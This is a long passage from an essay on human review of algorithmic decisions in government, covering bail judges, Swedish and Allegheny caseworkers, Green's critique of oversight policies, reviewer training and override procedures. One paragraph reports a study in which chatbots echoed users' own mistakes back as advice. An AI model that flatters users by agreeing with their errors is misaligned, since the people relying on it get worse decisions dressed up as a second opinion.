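American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of those for release and 54 per cent of those for detention.

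Comparing misconduct rates directly would favour strict judges, who release only the safest people. Angelova and colleagues therefore held the release rate constant. If a judge released 80 per cent of her defendants, they compared that group's misconduct with the misconduct they would expect if the algorithm had chosen which 80 per cent to release. They used the records of people released by lenient judges to estimate roughly how people detained by strict judges would have behaved. They could do this because the court assigned cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

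On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Judges who beat the algorithm and judges who did worse overrode it about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the variables it used, so a court could not have told them apart by monitoring override rates.

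Overrides also did some harm at the Swedish public employment service. Its caseworkers use a tool that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months and recommends either searching alone or joining a support programme. Rambjer's job market paper, *Prediction versus Discretion* (2025), applied the bail study's method to 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers. The caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the underlying score, and departed from it in 13.5 per cent of cases. Like the judges, they rejected the more intrusive recommendation far more readily, overriding 54 per cent of recommendations for a programme and 9 per cent of recommendations to search alone.

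If caseworkers are good at recognising who can manage without help, many of the people they leave to search alone should find work. Rambjer compared the employment rate among these people with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by leaving the same share to search alone. The caseworkers' rate was 1.3 percentage points lower, and only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The algorithm itself had limited accuracy. By the service's own count, it classified 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification. It relied heavily on postcodes because the service had little usable data on individuals.

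The caseworkers may have had a different aim, such as giving programmes to the people who would gain most from them. These are not always the people most likely to stay unemployed, since someone with poor prospects may gain nothing from a course. But if caseworkers had succeeded in this, total employment should have risen. Instead, Rambjer estimates that moving from no deviations to the average rate of deviation lowered the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. Over twelve months, the estimated effect was smaller and may have been due to chance.

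One result is more favourable to the caseworkers. They had to record a reason when they deviated from certain recommendations, and sometimes they wrote that the jobseeker had good chances of finding work alone. The employment rate of these jobseekers was 6.8 percentage points above the average expected from random assignment. Only 47 caseworkers gave this reason, and the jobseekers had been registered for months, so the caseworkers had more information than at a first meeting. Still, the result suggests that some of the harmful deviations came from the caseworkers' aims rather than an inability to predict.

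### Why the results differ

The Allegheny staff had an easier task than the judges. The tool used incorrect data, and anyone who opened the family's record could see the correct information. A bail judge who disagrees with a correctly calculated score has to predict a defendant's behaviour better than a formula built on thousands of earlier cases. The Allegheny study therefore shows that reviewers can catch errors in the data, but it shows much less about whether they can improve a forecast based on accurate data.

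Reviewers can improve such a forecast if they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks. Economists call this private information, even if it is written in the file. The bail judges had little of it, because they generally decided before a hearing of less than five minutes and worked from a report that mostly listed the algorithm's own inputs. The report also included some other facts, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the good judges said they gave weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

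Officials who have private information may therefore not use it well. The Swedish caseworkers talked to every jobseeker and asked 11 standard questions, which should have given them information the tool lacked, yet most still did worse than the tool. The back injury in the employment office example is obviously connected to the outcome, but an impression that somebody is well motivated may not be.

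Feedback probably matters too, although none of these studies tested it. Judges hear when a defendant they released commits a violent crime, but they can't find out whether a defendant they detained would have caused no trouble. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Swedish caseworkers would have learned little from their own decisions, because jobseekers who returned for a follow-up usually met a different caseworker and local offices took over anyone who joined a programme. The Allegheny screeners also received little useful feedback, but they could check a suspicious score against the record during the same call.

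The studies also differ in what they count as a good outcome. The law on bail sets a narrow, measurable aim, which is to release most people while keeping misconduct low, but child welfare has no comparably clear aim. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high and very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to history and particular risk factors and did not account for context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, though the study found no objection in principle to using algorithms.

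Those reasons might reflect insight, or they might be excuses for what the caseworkers had already decided to do. The transcripts cannot show which, because they record what people said but not what happened to the children. The same uncertainty applies to the Allegheny staff's objection to a two-year forecast. A study that scored their overrides against two-year outcomes would count some overrides as errors even if the staff had judged the immediate danger correctly. An agency has to decide what its officials should achieve before it can determine whether they improve on the tool.

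### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argued that governments should stop relying on human oversight to protect people from algorithms. He examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

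In his view, none of the three approaches works. An agency can get round a rule against solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. A right to human review afterwards helps only the people who ask for it. Rules that rely on discretion fail because people use their discretion badly. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live face-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

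Policies that call for meaningful involvement require the reviewer to have authority to override, understand the system, and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that officials in high-stakes settings usually have the authority already. He cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. He also sees the task itself as flawed, because agencies adopt algorithms they expect to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge the predictions, which is harder than making their own.

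The other half of the argument is that human review lets an agency advertise an algorithm's precision and answer every criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of its jobseeker algorithm but also described it as a mere "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use the system.

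Courts can rely on human review in the same way. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no use unless it is allowed to change sentences, and if it does change them, it needs to be good enough to do so.

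His alternative has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify the algorithm in writing before using it. It has to rule out uses that would be unjust however accurate the system was, and he gives police face recognition as an example. It then considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

- If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, officials should decide alone.
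- If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, it can do most or all of the work, and too much human involvement may make the results worse.
- In the two mixed cases officials should decide by default, and the agency should bring in the algorithm only as far as research shows that it helps them.

If the agency wants officials and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that they can do so. Green suggests starting with quick laboratory experiments on laypeople, then testing practitioners, and adopting the algorithm only if the practitioners' decisions improve. The agency must plan how it will monitor the arrangement after adoption.

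In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has approval. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public report and meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must consider the public's comments.

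### How far the field evidence supports him

The bail study, which appeared after Green's article, supports much of his first claim. Most judges had real authority to override, used it often, and made outcomes worse by the researchers' measures. The Swedish results were similar on average, again by the measures the researchers used.

The Allegheny study fits Green's argument badly. He mentions in half a sentence that staff there overrode many errors, and counters this with a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. That seems to give too little weight to a study of trained officials deciding real cases, when much of the evidence on the other side comes from experiments with laypeople. De-Arteaga and colleagues drew the opposite lesson for design, arguing that agencies should strengthen people's ability to notice and correct technical faults because such faults are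 always possible.

The fault also shows a weakness in Green's alternative. It arose when the tool drew data from live systems, so a laboratory test on clean data would probably have missed it, as would a council reading the agency's report. But Cheng and Chouldechova report that the fault lasted until February 2019, about two and a half years after the launch, and that the screeners did not know about it. Their overrides helped individual children, but neither study credits those overrides with exposing the fault. Green's criticism of human review therefore has some force even when reviewers are competent, because people who quietly compensate for a bad system make it easier to keep.

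The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is also too broad, because some people do it better than others. One judge in ten beat the algorithm, as did one Swedish caseworker in five. Rambjer also cites work by Grimon and Mills in social services, where people and an algorithm together improved outcomes. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that an agency should not expect an ordinary official to improve an algorithm's forecasts merely because she is allowed to change them. Green himself says that how much oversight could improve is an open question. He mentions one promising method, which is to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

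Human review may also have purposes besides accuracy. A citizen may be entitled to have a person listen to her, and the GDPR may require human involvement whatever its effect on error rates. These are good reasons to keep an official in the process, but they do not justify telling the public that the official makes a poor algorithm safe. An agency that keeps review so that citizens can be heard still has to find another way to deal with the errors.

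Green's second stage has been tested less than his criticisms, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to get strong public participation in such decisions. There is also some evidence that public attention can change decisions without improving them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. This is only a mild warning, because elections put pressure on individual judges, while a council would examine a whole system. Requiring an agency to produce evidence before relying on reviewers seems sound even if no council ever votes on it.

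### The choice between review, repair and not using the system

An agency needs to compare three results on similar cases: the algorithm alone, officials alone, and officials who see the algorithm's output. Before launch, it can run a trial with its own staff under their normal caseload. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of abuse, so the trial will give only a rough answer. If the agency also assigns real cases at random among qualified staff, it can later make the kind of comparison that was possible for the judges and the Swedish caseworkers.

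Reviewing every case makes sense if officials regularly learn something relevant that the algorithm lacks and have time to act on it. The Allegheny hotline nearly meets these conditions, since a screener spends 25 to 35 minutes on a call, hears the caller's account and can open the family's records. The Polish counsellors had about five minutes per interview, which gave them little chance to learn anything new and act on it.

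Reviewing selected cases can leave fewer errors than reviewing all of them, and it takes less work. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example have missing or outdated data, and that these contain 70 of the 100 errors. If Office A's staff review only those 200, catching 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and overturning 3 per cent of the right ones as before, they correct 28 errors and introduce about four. The office ends with 76 errors, compared with 87 if staff review every case, because reviewing the other 800 would correct 12 errors but introduce 23.

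Whether human review improves decisions depends on choosing the right cases. Gaps in the data, circumstances the algorithm does not cover, and decisions that would be hard to reverse are better grounds for selection than whether an output would trigger an intervention. An agency may be tempted to review only the outputs that would, because those draw complaints, but in Allegheny that would have left out many of the low scores that staff were best at correcting. The agency should also review a few of the remaining cases, since it may be wrong about where the errors are.

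Fixing the system is better than relying on overrides when officials keep making the same correction. If advisers repeatedly override a placement because the tool has no field for health, the office should add the field. Sometimes the problem is how the agency uses the scores. Rambjer found that the original Swedish algorithm raised employment among people left to search alone by 2.8 percentage points over random assignment. When the service applied cut-offs that varied with how long a person had been unemployed, the gain fell to 1.8 points. The service may have wanted to favour people who had waited longer, but this one design choice reduced the gain almost as much as the deviations of 892 caseworkers did.

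The remaining option is not to use the system, and it should stay open even after the agency has paid for the software. It is the right choice if the use is unjust in itself, or if neither repair nor review can reduce the system's errors to an acceptable level. The agency should also compare the system with the alternative, since officials working alone make mistakes too. Before Allegheny County had its tool, 63 per cent of investigated referrals led to no services, and afterwards 56 per cent did. This does not prove that the tool caused the improvement, but a county that dropped it would have to consider whether more families would again face investigations that led to no services.

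An employment office with a profiling tool could first add a question about health, then have advisers review only the cases where a person's answers or records suggest something the tool cannot assess. If a trial showed that the advisers still made more placements worse than better, the office would have to give them better information or choose different reviewers. If neither helped and the tool alone was not good enough, adding more review would not justify keeping it.

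## Choosing and qualifying the reviewers

If an office's advisers worsen more placements than they improve, the office may have chosen the wrong reviewers, or it may have chosen the right ones but not given them information they needed.

### What a reviewer has to know

The adviser who meets the woman with the back injury needs to know the law and the work, including what warehouse jobs involve and who in the town hires people who can't lift. The adviser also needs to know this particular tool, where it tends to go wrong, and the procedure for disagreeing with it, including what reasons the office accepts.

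Knowledge of the work helps people resist bad advice, but only to a limited extent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's answer was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the lay participants 75.5 per cent. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. When the AI added only its reasoning, the tutors did not do significantly better than the lay participants.

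People who know the work well may still not understand the tool. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a simulated session in which child-welfare screeners used a risk score similar to Allegheny's. The screeners had extensive training in the consequences of their decisions, but some were confused about how to use the score, and one said they had not known enough about what it meant. They would not have learned this from a general course on artificial intelligence. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes how researchers asked child-welfare staff in Allegheny County to help design the training materials, so that the staff had a say in what they needed to learn.

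The procedure for disagreeing with the algorithm takes the least time to teach and is easy to leave out of training. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots hesitated or struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the nose down, partly because their training was inadequate. An adviser has more time than a pilot, but she may well give up if she first has to find the override screen during a meeting with a jobseeker.

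### Which failures to teach

A tool can fail in hundreds of ways, and nobody will remember them all. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for choosing which patterns of failure to teach. They worked with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, but the measures suit any tool whose errors an agency can count:

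- Coverage = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong outputs
- Error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ right outputs that fit the pattern

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the 200 cases with missing or outdated data contained 70 of the 100 errors. That group has a coverage of 70 per cent and an error ratio of 70 to 130, or 0.54. Stringham and colleagues treated 0.5 as the minimum worth teaching, which means the tool is wrong in at least one such case in three, but they add that a lower ratio may be worth teaching where mistakes have very serious consequences. If "jobseekers over 50" took in 60 of the errors but also 400 right outputs, its coverage would be nearly as good, at 60 per cent, but its error ratio would be only 0.15. An adviser who learned to distrust every placement of an older person would do a lot of damage.

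They then tested whether such teaching works. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use an LLM to answer each of 20 questions. After learning descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, they judged the same questions again, and 18 of the 20 got better at anticipating its failures. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice. But on questions about moral scenarios, accuracy at anticipating failures fell from 64 to 12 per cent, apparently because people applied a description to questions it did not fit.

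An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues taught people the same descriptions and found that this did not make their answers more accurate when they had an LLM's help. Both results can be true, because someone may know that the model is probably wrong and still not know the right answer. For example, an adviser may have learned that the tool ignores health but be unable to judge which jobs a bad back rules out.

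The list of failures also goes out of date. Stringham and colleagues found five failure patterns worth teaching for an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, on one set of school mathematics problems, and one for its successor, GPT-4o. Advisers who keep using the old list after an update will distrust the tool in the wrong places.

### Experienced caseworkers, a specialist unit or a panel

Nobody seems to have compared these three kinds of reviewer directly, so an agency has to reason from studies of each.

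Experienced caseworkers are the obvious choice because they know the work and often meet the citizen. The adviser learned about the back injury by talking to the woman, and a reviewer elsewhere would know of it only if the adviser had written it down. But experience may also make some errors harder to see. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers short scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. Interviews had shown which place experienced officers would favour. After a cash-machine robbery, for instance, they would wait near the motorway, because such robbers nearly always escape in fast cars. The survey randomly varied whether the system recommended the place experienced officers would favour and whether it explained its recommendation.

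Across 294 completed scenarios, officers trusted a recommendation more when it matched their professional judgement. Explanations had no significant effect. Officers were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers can correct faulty advice that contradicts their experience, but will not correct errors that agree with their biases.

The study supports a weaker claim than the "only trust" that Selten and colleagues write at one point, since average trust was about 5.3 on a seven-point scale for expected recommendations and 4.9 for unexpected ones. They also measured whether officers trusted and followed the advice, not whether the officers chose the better place. Still, the finding is a warning for any agency that relies on professional experience as a safeguard, as are the Polish counsellors' assumptions about people in profile III.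 If the agency trained its algorithm on past decisions by the same staff, the algorithm and the staff may well make the same mistakes, and someone from outside has to look for them.

A specialist unit can review the tool's decisions. Its members would see output on thousands of cases from many offices, and could learn the tool's failure patterns much faster than an adviser who meets one bad placement a month. They also would not depend on the local manager's goodwill. But they work from case files, so within a few years they may know the tool better than the work. Advisers may also check less carefully because they expect the unit to catch what they miss.

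A mixed panel, such as a caseworker, a specialist in the tool and someone from another office, combines different kinds of knowledge but takes a lot of staff time. The teams in *Sibyl* discussed each case for five to ten minutes, so a panel of three would use 15 to 30 minutes of staff time per case. Panels are also prone to automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals, according to the research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Members should probably write down their views before anyone speaks, because otherwise the panel may adopt the view of whoever trusts the tool most.

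Letting caseworkers review the tool's output as they handle each case is sensible for most agencies, because only caseworkers deal with the citizen in person. A small specialist unit can look for errors that caseworkers share with the tool and keep the list of failures up to date. Panels are worth their cost for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as taking a child into care.

The agency then has to choose individuals, and seniority is a poor guide. Senior screeners in Allegheny were not measurably better at compensating for the faulty scores, and only one bail judge in ten beat the algorithm. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of programming students, reports that those who knew more about programming and those who enjoyed hard thinking relied on AI more appropriately. Both correlations were moderate, at about 0.37. None of the measures taken before the task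 predicted who would rely on the AI too much. If the same is true of officials, a questionnaire will not identify those who rely on the algorithm too much, so the agency has to watch candidates work on cases.

### What training changed in experiments, and what it left

The clearest experiment on training comes from process control. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft and excluded one who ignored the instructions. An automatic aid raised the alarm when something broke, identified the fault and suggested a repair. In a four-hour first session, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. In the second, they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly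 throughout training for half the students but missed two of ten faults for the others, and the experimenters made sure those students knew about the misses.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent also missed it, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. Experiencing this one failure taught the warned students more than the warning had. When the aid missed another fault later, 22 per cent of them missed it, compared with 18 per cent of the other group.

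The last fault in the test differed from the others because the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong cause. About 74 per cent of the students carried out the wrong repair, and the training made no difference. Most of those who followed the false advice had not checked every reading they needed, but a fifth had checked all the readings that proved it wrong.

Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which Manzey, Bahner and Hüper put false diagnoses into the training instead of missed alarms. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they monitored the system no more closely while the aid was silent. Each kind of training seems to have made people wary only of the kind of failure they had met. In a benefits office, practice on people whom the tool wrongly flags would therefore do little to help reviewers notice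 the people it wrongly passes over.

These were small experiments on students, and Bahner and colleagues tested them straight after training. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also report that an aid's failures affected people more than working with the aid for longer did. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, however, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This fits the experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the better group missed some faults.

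Recent trials with doctors are closer to an official's work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In summer 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to look at the AI's advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those offered the flawed advice scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those offered sound advice scored 85 per cent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

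Bad advice still had a large effect on doctors who had received 20 hours of good general training. The trial can't show whether the training made a difference, because every participant had received it. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested help at the moment of decision. All 72 doctors had AI training, and all received recommendations that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, amber or red rating that combined the judgements of three other models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A warning about the particular case therefore added to what training had provided. However, an agency that copied this approach would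 be asking its officials to rely on a second set of algorithms, and would need to find out what happens when the rating is green but the advice is wrong.

When officials question a chatbot instead of reading a score, it can repeat their own mistakes to them as advice. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that when users' errors spread into the AI's answers, both the advice and the users' final results got worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to repeat a user's wrong ranking, but did not stop errors from spreading. An adviser who gives a chatbot her view of a case before asking for its assessment should not treat its agreement as a second opinion.

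### A model curriculum

The example curriculum below is for employment office advisers who already know the job, and takes 24 hours, or three working days. It draws on the experiments above, but the hours are estimates and no agency has tested it as a whole.

| Part | Hours | What the advisers do |
|---|---|---|
| Law and field of work | 3 | Work through what the statute lets them consider, with cases that courts or appeal bodies reversed |
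| Deciding without the tool | 5 | Place 25 jobseekers from closed files, then compare reasons with colleagues |
| How this tool works | 3 | Trace one person's data from the form to the score, and learn what it predicts and what it has no field for |
| Failed cases | 7 | Review 40 real outputs, some wrong and some right, and learn the answer after each |
| Disagreeing | 3 | Carry out overrides in a training copy of the software, write the reasons, and defend one to a manager |
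| Test | 3 | Review 60 new cases at the normal pace |

The failed cases matter most and take the most work to collect. The agency often can't know whether a forecast was wrong, so it should start with errors it can prove: data that belonged to someone else, a fact the tool had no field for, a placement the office reversed on appeal. The set should include both people the tool wrongly passed over and people it wrongly picked out, because practice on one kind of error may not carry over to the other. Some of the wrong outputs should be convincing to experienced staff, and the specialist unit is better placed than the advisers to choose those.

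At least half of the 40 outputs should be right, and several of these should resemble a known failure, such as one for a jobseeker with a back injury who has already found an office job. Otherwise the advisers may learn to override whenever they see the word "injury", much as Stringham's participants applied a description where it did not fit. The trainer should also tell them how rarely the tool fails in ordinary work, because the training will show them far more failures in a day than they would normally see in months.

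### The pass test

An attendance certificate shows very little about whether an official can review an algorithm's advice well. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of a two-hour school workshop, recommends measuring behaviour as well as asking people what they have learned. This seems at least as important for officials whose decisions affect someone's income. A test of their behaviour also has to count harmful overrides. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. More detailed advice and explanations changed how often participants followed the AI but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

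Suppose that the test contains 20 wrong outputs and 40 right ones, and that in daily work the tool is wrong one time in ten. Right outputs are then nine times as common as wrong ones, so an adviser reduces the number of errors only if the share of wrong outputs she catches is more than nine times the share of right outputs she overturns. If all errors count equally, the minimum scores are:

| Right outputs overturned, of 40 | Wrong outputs she must catch, of 20 |
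|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 19 |

A reasonable rule for the employment office would require an adviser to catch at least ten of the 20 wrong outputs, overturn no more than two right ones, and give a reason for each override that an assessor accepts. An adviser who overturns five right outputs would fail, even if she catches all 20 wrong ones. An agency that weighs the two kinds of error differently would set different pass marks.

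*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper, identifies three ways to fail at this kind of judgement: trusting everything, rejecting everything, and checking only whether an output is plausible. The score reveals the first two, but to reveal the third, the test must include wrong outputs that look reasonable until the adviser opens the file.

Sixty cases are too few to rank people. An adviser who would overturn 5 per cent of correct outputs in the long run has about one chance in eight of overturning none of the 40 correct outputs in the test. The test can screen out someone who is clearly not ready, and the pooled results of 30 advisers can show whether the course works, but a difference of one or two cases between colleagues does not show that one is better. People also look harder when they know they are being tested. Test cases mixed into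 the ordinary queue can show later whether the skill lasts.

### Keeping the skill when the tool does most of the work

Officials who only confirm outputs get little practice in deciding. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, by the psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026), describes experiments in which assistance built for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time than assistance that supported deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is a short piece for policymakers and gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it provides little indication of how large or fast the decline is. But it suggests that an agency could measure a gain in speed during the first months and not notice that its reviewers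 were getting worse at detecting errors.

Staff turnover adds to the problem. Few of the Allegheny screeners had worked there before the tool arrived, and an office that has used a tool for ten years may have nobody left who has worked without it. New advisers should therefore spend their first weeks placing people without seeing the tool's output, while an experienced colleague checks their decisions.

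For everyone else, the office could hide the output in one case in ten until the adviser has recorded her own decision. She then sees the output and can reconsider before anything takes effect, so the jobseeker loses nothing. An adviser with 20 new cases a week would make two decisions a week before seeing the output. Nobody has established that one in ten is enough. The recorded decisions would also let the office continually compare its advisers with the tool, which it needs to do anyway.

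Members of a specialist unit should return to casework regularly, perhaps for a month each year. All reviewers need a session of about two hours each quarter on failures found since the last one, and another whenever the supplier changes the tool. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, so the office should repeat the pass test after six months of ordinary work. For 30 advisers, the initial course alone takes 720 hours, or about 18 working weeks for one person. An agency that finds this too much time should reconsider how many reviewers it needs before it shortens the course.

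### What qualification cannot do

Some of the students in the spacecraft experiment could see every reading and still carried out the wrong repair, even though they had no manager to fear and nothing to lose. An official has more reasons to follow the output, including the fear of consequences that the EDPS describes. Training can make the adviser more confident that the placement is wrong, but she will never be certain, and it does not change what happens to her if she is mistaken.

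The reviewer could pass the test easily and return to her job with no more time or authority than before. She would then recognise the wrong placement sooner, but would probably still confirm it.

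## Giving reviewers the authority, the procedure and the time to override

An adviser who recognises a wrong placement still needs permission and time to change it. Agencies set both through manuals, software settings and staffing plans, often before reviewers start work.

### Who may override alone

Requiring a supervisor's consent can stop harmful overrides, which were common among the bail judges and the Swedish caseworkers, but it can also stop corrective ones, and it takes time. If ten advisers each make three overrides a day and their manager spends five minutes on each, she needs two and a half hours a day to review them. She has usually not met the citizen, and may be no better than her advisers at spotting the tool's errors. If she is busy, she may approve only the overrides she can assess at a glance.

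Agencies often have a better basis for deciding when an official needs consent. The Home Office's *Levels of decision making* (2024), which is not about algorithms, sets out which officials may decide which British nationality cases. An executive officer, a fairly junior grade, can accept or reject a claim to automatic nationality. A senior caseworker must decide whether to accept evidence of paternity other than a birth certificate for certain children of unmarried parents. In March 2024 the Home Office moved decisions to treat someone's naturalisation or registration as void from senior executive officers to deputy directors. The grade depends on the kind of decision and, at least in that last case, seems to reflect how much the person affected stands to lose.

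An agency can apply a table like this whether or not the official agrees with the algorithm. If a training place costs enough to need a manager's signature, it should need one even when the tool recommends it. If only officials who disagree with the tool need a signature, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Allegheny County's override procedure was one-sided in the same way.

The drawback is that nobody looks at a poor override in a low-stakes case until a later sample includes it. New advisers could therefore need a colleague's agreement for their first 20 overrides. Where a manager must still consent, she should have a deadline, such as two working days, after which the override takes effect. If she refuses, she should record her reason and put her name on the decision. Managers may respond by letting every request lapse, which would make the check worthless, so the log should show how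 many requests they answered.

### Overrides as a limited budget

Some officials can override only a limited number of times, because places are scarce or because a manager will tolerate only so many overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models what a sensible official would do under such a limit. In the model, a caseworker in homelessness services gives a scarce housing place to one of two households. By default, the place goes to the worse-off household. She may depart from the default a fixed number of times, and doing so helps only if the other household would gain more from the place.

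The best policy for a reviewer with a limited number of overrides is to use one only when the gain is at least the value of keeping it for later. Suppose she has one override left and two decisions to go. In half of all decisions an override would gain nothing, and in the rest it would gain either 4 or 16 points of welfare, with equal probability. If she saves the override for the last decision, it is worth 5 points on average, so she should use it now for a gain of 16 but not for a gain of 4. With three decisions to go, the threshold rises from 5 to 7.75 because she has more chances to gain 16 points later.

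So an official under a quota will knowingly let some wrong outputs stand, and given the quota she is right to. Pokharel and colleagues also prove that the size of the gains does not affect how often she overrides, because doubling every gain also doubles the threshold. Her override rate depends on how the gains are spread across cases. If a few cases offer far larger gains than the rest, she should save her overrides for those, and if most gains are similar, she should use her overrides early and routinely. This is another reason not to infer much from an override rate, since two offices may override equally often even when far more is at stake in one.

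The model optimistically assumes that the official always knows what an override would gain and that her overrides never make things worse. Most of the bail judges performed far less well.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the default in favour of a type of housing more often when people had recently moved out of it and freed places. They also departed from the default more on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. One would expect this of people spending a budget, but staffing and intake schedules could also produce the pattern, and Pokharel and colleagues present it as descriptive only. They inferred the default from past assignments, so an "override" here is a departure from the usual pattern, and the caseworker may never have seen a recommendation.

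An agency can remove a limit on overrides if it comes only from what a manager will tolerate, but no override can place a household in a flat that does not exist.

### Whether to ask for reasons

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. It applies fixed rules to case records and recommends which action an official should consider next. The official accepts or rejects the recommendation. Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year obtaining documents about the tool. It reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials had to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and had longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group repeated both points in its August 2025 complaint to the UK data-protection regulator, which it summarises in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the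 UK Government*. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International add that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without recording reasons.

The Home Office had said earlier, in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), that it set no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encouraged staff to reject any action they considered inappropriate. It also said that accepting a recommendation did not start the action, because an official still had to enter it in the main casework system. The Commissioner accepted this description, but he was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its user guides, not whether the review worked.

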